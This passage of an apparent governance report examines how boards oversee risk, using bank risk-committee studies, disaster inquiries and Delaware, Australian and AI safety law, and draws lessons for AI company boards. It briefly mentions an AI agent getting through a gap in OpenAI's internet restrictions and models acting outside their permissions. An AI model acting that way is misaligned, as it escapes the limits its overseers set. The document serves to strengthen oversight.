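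The chairs rarely disagreed with managers about risk policy. The average answer was 1.7 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5. This could mean that chairs settled problems by phone before meetings, or that chairs who had come to like the chief risk officer stopped pressing. Chairs found it fairly easy to stay sceptical, rating the difficulty at 2 out of 5, but those who had lost their scepticism might not have noticed.

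The study relies on what chairs said about their own committees and doesn't trace individual decisions, so it can't show whether the committees changed them. It is good evidence, though, that directors without a risk management background can get information that doesn't pass through the chief executive. That makes them more independent, but the chief risk officer is still part of management.

Chairs said that regulation took up an average of 54% of their committees' meeting time, often because they were preparing for an inspection or responding to the last one. A committee that met six times a year for three hours each time would have about eight hours a year left for everything else. Among transcripts with a clear answer, one AI model classified 38% as showing that the committee had enough time for new issues, while the other classified 75% that way. Even so, no chair whose bank had set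 up its committee because of the law wanted to give the work back to the audit committee.

### Powerful risk managers and confident experts

If having a committee makes little difference, the strength of the people who manage and oversee risk may matter more. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of this strength for 72 large US banks. Four of its six items concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board committee that oversees risk has an independent director with financial experience, and whether it meets more often than average.

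Between 1995 and 2010, banks that scored higher on the index had lower tail risk the following year. The average loss on a bank's worst days was 4.7%, and a bank one standard deviation higher on the index would have lost between 4.1% and 4.4%. Banks that scored well before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

Ellul and Yerramilli's findings don't contradict those of Balasubramanyan and colleagues. Ellul and Yerramilli count any board committee that oversees risk, including a combined audit and risk committee, so every bank in their sample has one. They measure how strong the arrangements are, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measure what happens when a law requires them to exist.

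Ellul and Yerramilli also tried to separate the effect of the officer's power from that of the board's oversight. During the crisis, the lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with better board oversight. Over the whole period, neither the officer's power nor the board's oversight had a clear effect on its own once they allowed for lasting differences between banks. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in later years, and they didn't strengthen it more than other banks did. One lasting difference may be that some banks have a culture that favours both large risks and weak controls.

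*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and performed worse during it. The study also tested whether powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve anything, and found no evidence that they had.

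*Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2011) suggests two explanations for the link between directors' financial expertise and risk-taking. Experts may have been at ease with complicated products because they understood them, and they may have understood what shareholders stood to gain. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and owes $90 million, so the shareholders own $10 million. A bet has an equal chance of gaining $20 million or losing $30 million, for an average loss of $5 million. But the shareholders either gain $20 million or lose only their $10 million, so on average they gain $5 million, while the lenders or the government bear the rest of the loss. A director who works for the shareholders and understands this calculation has a reason to vote for the bet.

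*Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) found a similar pattern at 200 German cooperative banks, where more expertise went with more risk and no better performance. It attributes this to overconfidence among the entrepreneurs on the boards. Members own these banks and can't trade their stakes like ordinary shares, so the shareholders' bet is probably a weaker explanation there.

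Ellul and Yerramilli count a financially experienced director as a sign of good oversight, while Minton and colleagues find that such directors were associated with more risk. Both could be right if experts behave differently when looking for problems than when helping to plan the bank's growth. Frequent meetings, rather than directors' experience, may also explain the first study's result.

### How far this applies to AI companies

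The bank studies are a poor guide to whether a law requiring safety committees would work at AI companies. Stulz and colleagues' theory supports having a committee where risks are complex and no rulebook exists for measuring them, which fits frontier AI better than a mid-sized bank. An AI company required to have a committee might therefore benefit more than the banks that were required to have one. A company that chooses to set one up cannot expect to do as well as the banks that did so voluntarily, because those banks' results may come from the caution that led them to want a committee.

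Researchers would also struggle to repeat these studies with AI developers. In banking, they can measure outcomes using daily share prices and the repayment of thousands of loans. An AI model that could help someone build a weapon may not affect its developer's share price until somebody uses it for that. There are also too few AI companies for this kind of study. If six had a safety committee and six didn't, the effect would have to be at least 1.6 standard deviations for a study to detect it, by the rough calculation used for the 14 banks.

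A safety committee may not be trying to reduce risk as the public understands it. The worst harm from a frontier model could exceed the developer's entire value, so its shareholders are in much the same position as those in the example of the bank's bet. Yilmaz found that when US regulators relaxed oversight, the affected banks became riskier but also more profitable and more valuable. A committee that serves only shareholders could do its job well and still approve a launch that outsiders would reject. It therefore matters whether a committee's charter requires it to protect the public.

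The findings on expertise are relevant to recruitment, because a board that advertises for "AI expertise" could get someone experienced in building models or someone experienced in finding faults in them. Someone who has spent years training AI models can spot a weak test, but may also be comfortable with risks that would alarm an outsider.

Directors can also check some of the things that Ellul and Yerramilli measured, even if they don't understand the safety tests. They can find out whether the head of safety is an executive officer and how that person's pay compares with the head of product's. They can also add up how many hours the committee spent last year on the models and how many on paperwork for regulators.

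## What accident inquiries found about boards

Outsiders can rarely read what managers told a board committee, even when they can count how often it met. After a disaster, investigators can sometimes obtain the papers, interview the staff and compare what directors heard with what was actually happening.

### Ten disasters and their boards

To find out whether well-governed companies are also safer, Britain's nuclear regulator commissioned the research that Shaw mentions. For the Health and Safety Executive's *Exploring the Relationships Between Corporate Governance and Safety* (2023), the researchers first looked for existing studies, but none of the seven worth including answered the question, so they turned to ten disasters. These were the explosions at the Texas City and Pembroke refineries and on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, the Fukushima accident, the Brumadinho dam collapse,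 the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, and deaths in the maternity services of two English hospital trusts. The researchers compared the investigation reports with the Wates Principles, a British code of good governance for large private companies.

Eight themes recurred. Three concern why bad news never reached the board: departments worked in isolation, contractors had a financial interest in pleasing the company, and leaders showed that they wanted only good news, which the researchers call a "demand for positivity". Three concern how boards handled the bad news they did receive: they understood the risks poorly, fell into biases such as groupthink, and failed to learn from earlier accidents or denied that there was anything to learn. The last two are cultures that slowly became toxic, and responsibility spread so widely that nobody could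 say which director was accountable.

The Health and Safety Executive concluded that many boards could not even act as an "intelligent customer" on safety. The nuclear industry uses this term for a buyer who couldn't do the work but knows enough to judge whether to accept it. A non-specialist director needs roughly the same ability. In an example from one of the seven earlier studies, the board responsible for the Buncefield oil depot had not questioned the site's safety report, which described the conditions the company aspired to rather than those on the site.

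Some leaders failed for reasons other than ignorance, and more training would not have done much for them. Before the Challenger and Brumadinho disasters, senior people overrode those with the best technical understanding. At one of the hospital trusts, board members felt "angry and hurt" at criticism and tried to discredit staff survey results.

The researchers also doubt that independent directors are independent enough. They compare these directors to a safety barrier with holes in it, because a company can "capture" them and they have the same biases as everyone else. The researchers think warning directors about bias probably won't be enough, which fits the debate experiments in which judges who knew about a bias did no better. The researchers would rather add scrutiny from outside the company.

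The evidence about boards comes from fewer than ten disasters, because two of the ten happened at NASA, a government agency with no board of directors. Investigators also often write about "leaders" without specifying how senior they were, so the researchers had to judge whether a passage referred to the board.

### What failures alone can't show

As Shaw notes, the study doesn't show that good governance produces good safety. One reason is that it covered only failures, because inquiries publish a lot about them. Safe companies are much harder to identify, since a company without accidents may just have been lucky.

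Studying only failures can be badly misleading. Suppose that ten companies out of 100 have a disaster, and that eight of those ten had boards that dismissed bad news. If 72 of the other 90 boards did the same, the disaster rate is 10% for both dismissive boards (8 of 80) and receptive ones (2 of 20), so listening made no difference. If only 18 of the other 90 boards were dismissive, the rates are 31% (8 of 26) and 3% (2 of 74), and listening looks very important. An inquiry into the ten disasters would produce the same findings in both cases.

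The researchers suspect that many organisations have these faults but escape scrutiny because they haven't had a disaster. They may well be right, but the more common the faults are, the less they explain why these ten organisations had disasters and others didn't. Among the earlier studies, those of hospitals, mostly American, come closest to a proper comparison. Better hospitals tended to have boards that prioritised patient safety and set measurable goals. However, most of those studies looked at a single point in time, so the better hospitals might have just had more time to set goals.

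Investigators also know which warning turned out to matter, whereas directors saw it among hundreds of others. Inquiries can also leave out the board. According to the Belfer Center's *How BP Commission Dropped Ball*, the US national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill ignored the role of BP's directors. Inquiries are therefore good evidence of what a company knew and how far up the information travelled, but weaker evidence of why directors acted as they did or whether a different board would have prevented the accident.

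### The warnings BP's committee received

In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid escaped and ignited, and the explosions killed 15 people and injured at least 170. The US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent review, and BP appointed a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people at BP's five US refineries, as well as managers elsewhere (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

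BP's board already had a committee that monitored safety, but none of BP's directors had a background in refinery operations or process safety, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. The committee depended on an annual report from management. The Baker panel never spoke to the directors, but it read the reports for 1999 to 2005 and parts of the committee's minutes.

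The reports gave a lot of space to injury rates, which had improved. Managers had promised to start monitoring leaks and overdue inspections in 2003, but that year's report to the committee covered neither. In the same period, leaks were increasing at the Toledo refinery and overdue inspections at Whiting. The committee might have missed these increases even if managers had kept their promise, because BP combined the figures from different refineries as they moved up the company. If four refineries each cut their overdue inspections from 100 to 80 while a fifth's rose from 100 to 160, the total would fall from 500 to 480, and the directors would see an improvement.

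According to the report the committee received for 2005, safety was consistent with BP's record of improvement, "excluding the Texas City incident". A director does not need engineering knowledge to object to a safety report that leaves out an explosion.

Even so, the committee received a useful warning three times. The reports for 2002 and 2003 both disclosed that parts of BP were not following its own safety rules. The report for 2004 found "no material improvement" in the widespread tolerance of such lapses. Each report also described what managers would do about the problem. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel inferred from the repetition that management's remedies weren't working. Any director who had kept the previous year's report could have made the same inference. The panel saw only some of the minutes, so a director may have done so.

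Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the CSB, said that BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" safety audits and risk information (Claims Journal, 2007). The committee's reports suggest some of both. The directors needed better information because they didn't get the figures for each refinery. They also needed to press managers harder about broken rules, after receiving three years of warnings about them.

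Pressing for action would have been difficult too, because BP's records of completed work were unreliable. In 2005, auditors found that the Cherry Point refinery had never tested the fire-water systems in two of its units. A 2002 audit had raised the problem, but staff had marked it as solved "with intent of compliance—not actual compliance", in the 2005 auditors' words. A director who asked whether the refinery had dealt with the 2002 findings would have heard that it had. At the Carson refinery, 62 pressure vessels were overdue for inspection in 2002 and 166 in 2005. Little of this reached even BP's top executives, because the audit reports went mainly to the refineries' own managers.

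BP's board had the authority to intervene. It had delegated the running of the company to the chief executive within written limits, two of which concerned safety. One required him to consider how the safety consequences of his actions would affect long-term shareholder value, and the other forbade unsafe treatment of workers. Neither included a number, so it was hard to tell when he had breached them. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, executives told the Texas City refinery to cut its 2005 budget by a further 25%, even though it had had three major accidents in 2004. Directors who learned of that plan in time could have challenged it without knowing any chemistry.

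### An expert for the refineries and an explosion at sea

The Baker panel recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor for at least five years. In 2007 BP appointed L. Duane Wilson, a retired head of refining at ConocoPhillips who had served on the panel. He reported to the chair of the board's safety committee, which promised to publish a report based on his findings. This arrangement was better than most in mining or nuclear power because the expert answered to a director, stayed for years and knew the subject well.

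But BP described Wilson's task as assessing progress on the panel's recommendations at its US refineries, so he apparently had no reason to look at drilling. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon.

The BP board's expert was monitoring the part of the company where the Texas City accident had happened. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) found that BP had developed a robust risk management system after Texas City, but that Macondo had not benefited from it. The company was still introducing the system while it planned and drilled the well, and had not done its own assessment of major accident risks there. In 2008 it had also considered agreeing with its drilling contractors on who would be responsible for each safety barrier, but it did not follow through.

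The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) also found that BP's performance measures still favoured production and personal safety over process safety. BP was probably not unusual in this. CSB guidance for offshore boards later cited an industry report that found process safety was among the least discussed topics at board meetings.

After the spill, BP added Frank "Skip" Bowman to its board. He had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and served on the Baker panel. In 2007, the CSB had asked BP to add one director with refinery experience. By the time the CSB closed that request in 2016, BP had recruited several directors with relevant backgrounds, and the board's safety committee was using an independent refinery expert.

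Wilson's job was to help make refineries safer, so the accident at Macondo, an offshore well, isn't evidence that his appointment failed. The mistake was to define the job by the last accident. An AI company could easily do the same. If a scare about biological weapons led its board to hire a biologist, the directors might become well informed about biology but learn nothing about an AI agent that can get round its internet restrictions. One inexpensive precaution would be to have the adviser list each year the serious hazards that nobody outside management has examined.

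### A certificate in place of a number

The Brumadinho dam in Brazil held waste from an iron ore mine owned by Vale. When it collapsed in January 2019, the mudflow killed 270 people. Dams of its type, which the owner raises in stages on top of the waste already inside, had failed before. The collapse of one at a mine that Vale half-owned killed 19 people in 2015.

Vale had expert advice on the dam's stability. Outside engineers had to certify that the dam was stable, and in 2018 the German company TÜV SÜD did so. Its engineers had calculated a "factor of safety" of 1.09 for the most worrying kind of failure. At 1.0, the forces that would make a slope slide equal those that hold it in place, so 1.09 left a margin of 9%. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3, but TÜV SÜD accepted the lower figure.

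The Health and Safety Executive cites the Brumadinho dam collapse as a case where contractors may have felt pressure to write what managers wanted to see. The US Securities and Exchange Commission charged Vale in 2022 with misleading investors about the safety of its dams, and Vale settled the case the following year. The tailings standard written after the collapse is meant to make reviewers less dependent on the companies that hire them.

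It is hard to tell what Vale's directors knew, because the accounts that the Health and Safety Executive consulted sometimes contradict each other. But the form of the evidence would have been a problem for any board. A certificate can only record "stable" or "not stable", so it looks the same whether the margin is 9% or 90%. Directors who saw only the certificate would have had an independent opinion but no means of challenging it. If they had also seen the calculation, they could have asked, without needing an engineer, who had chosen the minimum margin, what other experts recommended, and whether any other firm had declined to sign.

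When an outside assessor reports that an AI model "meets the company's threshold", a board should likewise insist on seeing how close the result was to that threshold.

### Pike River's quiet committee

On 19 November 2010, methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, killing 29 men. The mine was new, far behind on production and short of money. A royal commission reported in 2012 that the directors had not made sure managers were controlling the risks. The directors had relied on what managers told them without verifying it.

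This was the simplest of these cases in technical terms. Methane can explode when it makes up roughly 5% to 15% of the air, and anyone can understand a count of the times it reached that level. The commission found 21 reports of explosive concentrations in the mine's last 48 days. The board also had some mining experience, since its chair had spent his career in the industry, though mainly in gold. According to the commission, he generally assumed things were under control unless somebody told him otherwise.

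Pike River's board had a health and safety committee, but the committee had not met for 13 months before the explosion. The committee could have asked for the gas readings or sent an outside coal-mining expert underground, and the board could then have stopped production until the ventilation was adequate. A researcher who counted committees, as in the bank studies, would have included this one even though it was not meeting.

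A director who assumes that silence means safety will usually be right, because most managers tell the truth most of the time. That makes the habit hard to break. A committee can protect itself by requiring a figure at every meeting, even when nothing is wrong, so that a missing figure is a warning. At an AI company, the figure could be the number of times a model acted outside its permissions in the past month.

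### Two banks that changed the measurement

JPMorgan Chase had both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer in 2012, when traders in its London investment office lost about $6 billion. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) describes the committee's three members. One ran the American Museum of Natural History, another ran a manufacturing and technology company, and the third ran a family investment company and had last worked on Wall Street in 1985. In July the bank added the retired chairman of KPMG International, an accounting firm.

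Jamie Dimon, who was both chairman and chief executive, defended the committee before the Senate. He said the London office had misinformed senior managers, and "to the extent that we were misinformed, we were misinforming them". He thought it unrealistic to expect the committee to catch such a thing. He was probably right about the committee the bank had, but its weakness was that the directors got their information from managers, who got it from the traders' own office, which had its own risk officer. A committee of three retired traders with the same papers might have asked better questions, but it would still have relied on the traders' office for the answers.

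Some of the regulators whom Bank Director interviewed thought that committee members didn't have to be experts. Bert Otto, an official at the OCC, wanted people who demand data and "keep asking 'Why?'" That question would have been useful in January 2012. A Senate investigation later established that the London office adopted a new model for calculating its value at risk that month, and its reported risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million while the traders were increasing their positions. The head of a museum could ask why reported risk fell as the positions grew, provided that somebody showed the committee both facts.

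Silicon Valley Bank did something similar ten years later. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. In 2022 its measure of this risk exceeded the bank's limit. Managers then changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits, which lowered the reported risk without changing the bank's bond holdings. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

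The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, concluded that the directors had not received adequate information from management and had not held managers accountable. The bank had a risk committee, but for about eight months of 2022 it had no chief risk officer. The chairs whom Stulz and colleagues interviewed relied mainly on that officer, so the board should have responded urgently to the vacancy.

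Managers have an incentive to find fault with a measure just after it has gone over the limit. But new models and assumptions are sometimes better than the old ones, and a board that forbade changes would end up with outdated measures. Directors can instead ask for results under both the old and new methods for a few months, and have someone other than the managers concerned explain the difference. An AI company may change its safety framework several times a year, so its launch reports could state whether the model would have passed under the version in force at the previous launch.

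### Which of the four conditions was missing

All these boards had the legal authority to halt the work, refuse the money or replace the chief executive. The inquiries describe no director who tried to do so and failed, but that doesn't prove the boards' stopping power was real. Dimon, for instance, both ran JPMorgan and chaired its board, so a director who wanted to close a trading desk over his objections might have found little support. The boards never tested their power because they saw no reason to use it. The other three conditions differ more from case to case.

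| Case | Timing | Discernment | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City | Three annual warnings | No refinery background, but the repetition was plain | Reports came from management |
| Deepwater Horizon | Three years after the Baker panel reported | The inquiries don't settle it | The expert covered only refineries |
| Brumadinho | Months after the certificate | "Stable" concealed a thin margin | The company paid the certifiers |
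| Pike River | 48 days of gas readings | Almost none needed | No check on managers' word |
| JPMorgan | Months after the new model | Little experience of trading | Managers relied on the traders' office |
| Silicon Valley Bank | About a year after the limit was exceeded | Needed to question an assumption about deposits | No chief risk officer for much of that time |

Lack of independence was the most consistent weakness. Even where outsiders were involved, they looked at the wrong part of the company or depended on the people they were supposed to check. Timing was less of a problem, since most of these boards would have had months or years to act if somebody had told them what was happening.

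The discernment column is surprising because much of the evidence that directors missed was not very technical. They could have noticed a fault that appeared in three reports, a count of gas readings, or a risk figure that halved overnight. This suggests that a board of non-specialists can do a lot with better access to information, even before it recruits any experts.

That conclusion warrants caution, and not only because of the general bias of studying failures. Investigators have to explain an accident to the public, so they tend to emphasise warnings that the public can understand. If an accident happened because of a subtle error that only a few specialists could have detected, an inquiry might barely mention the board. Inquiries may therefore under-represent cases in which directors needed expertise.

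They may also be more common in AI, where few measurements have a meaning as settled as that of a gas reading. Pike River's 48 days is much longer than the gap between some of OpenAI's releases in 2026, and an AI board will not receive three annual warnings about the same model.

An AI company's board could commission an inquiry after a near miss, rather than waiting for a disaster, and publish the findings. One such near miss was when an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions. The Health and Safety Executive strongly favours independent investigations over internal ones, partly because directors rarely volunteer accounts of their own mistakes. The investigators would need to read all of the committee's minutes and question the directors about them, which the Baker panel had no chance to do.

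## What the law lets directors demand, and when failing to ask is a breach

A serving director can ask for the company's records at any time and often has a legal right to them, whereas investigators usually see a board's papers only after something has gone wrong. The law also expects directors to take an interest in what they oversee, so a director can be liable for never asking.

### What directors can obtain

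OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. Under Delaware law, a director may examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their role as a director. Each director has this right individually and can use it without majority support from the board. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, where the company must prove that the director's purpose is improper.

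A director's right to inspect company records is strong but awkward to use. It covers records that already exist, which at an AI company might include test logs and staff criticisms of a draft risk report. It doesn't require anyone to explain those records or run a second test. A director who has to sue for a document has probably lost the goodwill of the people who could explain it. An individual director generally can't hire an expert at the company's expense unless the board or a committee agrees.

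British practice partly fills that gap. Under long-standing governance guidance for listed companies, directors should be able to take independent professional advice at the company's expense when they judge it necessary. A non-specialist could use this to hire a biologist to spend a week on a safety case. But this guidance doesn't create a statutory right, and a company that isn't listed in London would have to adopt it by choice.

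German law gives more power to the board as a body. A large German company has a management board that runs it and a separate supervisory board that appoints and monitors the managers. The supervisory board can demand a report on the company's affairs at any time, inspect the books and commission experts for particular tasks. A single member can also demand a report, but it goes to the whole supervisory board, so no member can investigate privately. Certain transactions need the supervisory board's consent.

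The reports still come from the managers. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, Germany let audit committee members at listed companies question the heads of some departments directly, through the committee's chair. This right helps with accounting and internal audit but might not cover the people who test an AI model.

An AI company could combine the best parts of all three systems by writing rules that let any director see the records, order a written report and pay an outsider to read both.

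### Relying on someone who knows more

Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers, employees or outside experts tell them. The directors must reasonably believe the subject is within that person's expertise, and the company must have chosen any outside expert with reasonable care.

Few non-specialists would join a board without legal protection for relying on experts, but that protection is much the same whether or not the expert works for the chief executive. A director who accepted management's word without asking further would normally be as well protected as one who insisted on an independent reviewer, even though the board can learn far more from the reviewer.

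The condition about expertise does give directors something to check, because an expert on training AI models isn't necessarily one on biological weapons.

### When failing to oversee is a breach

The main American doctrine on directors who fail to ask comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. The company paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements, and shareholders sued the directors for not preventing it. The judge approved a settlement and explained when directors could be liable for such a failure. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the explanation ten years later. Directors breach their duty of oversight if they:

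1. make no good-faith effort to set up a system that would inform them of the company's main risks, or
2. set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring serious warnings.

In both cases the shareholders must show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they weren't doing their job. A board that designed a poor system or misunderstood a warning hasn't breached this duty.

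Shareholders usually lose for procedural reasons too. Because they are suing on the company's behalf, they have to show that the board can't decide impartially whether the company should sue. They must do this before they can question witnesses, so they rely mostly on documents obtained by inspecting the company's records. Most large Delaware companies also excuse their directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. The Delaware Supreme Court recognised that these claims are difficult to plead and harder to prove, even when it let one proceed, according to Willkie's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand* (2019).

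Courts have been especially reluctant to punish directors for missing a business risk when nobody broke the law. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to risky mortgages.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Supreme Court let a claim proceed concerning Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak. According to the allegations summarised in VanHofwegen's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, none of these reports reached the board, and the minutes never mentioned them. The board had no food safety committee.

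The lower court had dismissed the case because Blue Bell's directors received reports on the company's operations, according to JD Supra. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed in 2019. The directors argued that regulators already inspected the company's factories, but the court held that complying with regulations didn't show that the board had its own way of monitoring food safety. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) describes the ruling as an application of the existing duty, not a "sea change".

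In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 Max aircraft killed 346 people. The shareholders' evidence suggested that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board didn't regularly discuss it. Managers reported on safety when they chose to, and the board had no way to hear staff's safety complaints. The claim also survived on the second ground, because the directors had allegedly accepted management's assurances after the first crash without investigating for themselves.

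*Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places the Boeing case in a series of cases that followed product-safety disasters. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* also covers successful pleadings about drug regulations and financial reporting. At both Blue Bell and Boeing, the risk was central to the business, managers had warnings that the board didn't see, and the minutes showed no routine for discussing it. The directors didn't need to understand microbiology or flight software to set up such a routine.

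Both rulings only allowed the claims to continue. Neither case went to trial, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the Boeing case.

An AI company whose board had no regular way of hearing about model safety would be in much the same position as Blue Bell. If the board had a safety committee that met and kept minutes, its directors would be fairly safe from a claim that they had set up no oversight, even if the committee asked weak questions. A committee that didn't meet, as at Pike River, would probably give its members less protection.

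### Australian directors who didn't read or question the papers

In Australia, the corporate regulator can sue directors for carelessness without proving bad faith. The courts ask what a reasonable person in the same position would have done, so their rulings give more detail on how closely directors must read and question what managers provide.

Centro, a shopping-centre group, published accounts in 2007 that wrongly classified roughly A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Managers and the auditors missed the mistake, and the directors approved the accounts. In 2011 the Federal Court found that the directors had breached their duties, though the non-executives paid no fines. The directors knew about the loans and needed no special accounting skill to see that the figures were wrong. *ASIC and The Star* (Hanrahan, 2026) quotes the judge's "core, irreducible requirement" that directors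 take all reasonable steps to be able to guide and monitor management.

In the latest case, by contrast, the non-executive directors won. Star Entertainment ran casinos and did business with "junkets", which bring in wealthy gamblers and often give them credit. *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, published by the regulator ASIC, reports that the court found in March 2026 that the former chief executive and the former chief legal and risk officer had breached their duties, but cleared all seven non-executives. ASIC chose not to appeal against the dismissal of its case against the seven.

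Mondaq's *The Star Decision* describes what these directors had seen. In 2017 and 2018 they approved higher credit limits for two junket operators by circular resolution, a written vote without a meeting. One director then asked for a paper on the first operator. It arrived in a 235-page pack, with an appendix noting that the man had reportedly been in detention in China over alleged money laundering, but the paper didn't draw attention to this. Later in 2018 the accounting firm KPMG found faults in how Star vetted junkets. The directors received only a summary, which left out the faults and said that managers had agreed how to respond to the recommendations.

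Two earlier outside reviews had been reassuring. The judge decided that a reasonable director would have assumed managers were still handling the risk and would raise any serious problem. ASIC's case was also awkward because ASIC accused the executives of withholding information from the same directors it accused of failing to act.

The director who asked for a paper did what governance experts recommend, but the paper put the important fact in an appendix. A better follow-up would have been to ask its author for the worst thing they had found about the operator. Directors would be even less likely to ask such questions on an AI board that approves launches by email between meetings.

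The directors also argued that nobody could absorb such long packs. According to Clayton Utz's *The role of AI in corporate governance*, some critical papers had arrived only minutes before a meeting. The judge rejected the argument because a board can control the information it receives. He accepted that directors might use AI under a formal policy to help them understand their papers, but they still have to read the papers themselves.

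Directors may rely on managers unless they know, or should know, of a reason not to. Mondaq's *ASIC v Bekier* adds that directors of high-risk businesses must be more willing to probe and challenge. Even so, the seven directors in that case won, although the judge said the evidence didn't portray a board "actively pressing management with difficult questions". ASIC hadn't proved that their weak questioning, though poor governance, was unlawful.

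The court fined the chief executive A$700,000 and the legal and risk officer A$400,000 for not informing the board properly, and disqualified them from managing companies for six and seven years respectively (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026, *ASIC v Bekier*). Both appealed in July, according to Mondaq's *Star Ruling Highlights Corporate Governance Hazards*.

### What AI laws require of boards

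AI laws mostly put duties on the company and leave it to decide what its directors will do.

| Law or code | What the company must do | What it means for directors |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Assess and reduce systemic risks | A board committee or another independent body oversees the work |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents | They receive staff disclosures every quarter |
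| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | It has no staff-disclosure channel |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents and pay for an annual audit | They receive summaries of staff disclosures every quarter |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to making the board responsible for AI risk. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that accept its safety chapter agree to make the supervisory part of the board, or another suitable independent body, responsible for overseeing systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. They also agree to give the overseers enough staff, money and access to information. This covers much of what a non-specialist director needs, but the code doesn't require the overseers' approval for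 a launch.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies in full to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must describe how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but they choose who does the reviewing. Only the state's attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The company pays the penalty, and the law sets none for directors.

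The law does give directors one right to information that doesn't depend on managers' discretion. The company must give staff who handle the risk of critical incidents an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director whom a report accuses. Violating the company's own safety framework also breaks the law, so an engineer could use the channel to report that the company had skipped a test its framework required.

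Quarterly sharing is slow for a company that releases models every few weeks. If concerns arise at random times, directors will hear about them after six weeks on average, and sometimes after three months. A board could ask to see each report within a day. The ban on retaliation covers reports to "a person with authority over the covered employee", and it isn't clear that this includes a single independent director. An engineer who wants to write to one should probably use the official channel as well.

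New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower provisions and requires no independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini notes that the law also expressly bars private lawsuits to enforce it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The report must assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real power, which would help directors judge how much influence their head of safety has.

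These terms are better than those of most of the expert panels in mining and nuclear power. But the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. The company may also hire a different auditor each year, which lets it drop a critical one. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to meet the directors or give them the full version. A safety committee could insist on both when the company signs the audit contract.

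An annual audit usually comes too late to affect a particular launch. By the time the auditor finds that staff skipped a test in February, the company may have released several more models.

These laws may affect directors more through Delaware corporate law than through their own penalties. Under Delaware law, directors are rarely liable for missing a business risk, but they can be liable for ignoring a breach of law. Once California requires a company to follow its own framework, failing to follow it becomes a breach of law. That would make it easier to sue a director who knew the company had launched a model without a required safeguard and did nothing. The Delaware and California attorneys general also have agreements with OpenAI about its safety oversight.

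### Real questions or a paper record

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021), written by lawyers who advise boards, stresses that boards should document their oversight in records they can show to shareholders who demand them. In 2025 Delaware limited what shareholders can normally inspect mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, so those documents now matter even more.

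This encourages boards to put safety on the agenda, which Blue Bell's directors apparently hadn't done, but it does much less to improve the discussion. A committee can hear a presentation every quarter, ask two polite questions and record that it "discussed model safety", and that would probably defeat a claim that the board had no system. The chairs of bank risk committees spent about half their meeting time on regulation, and directors of AI companies could end up doing the same.

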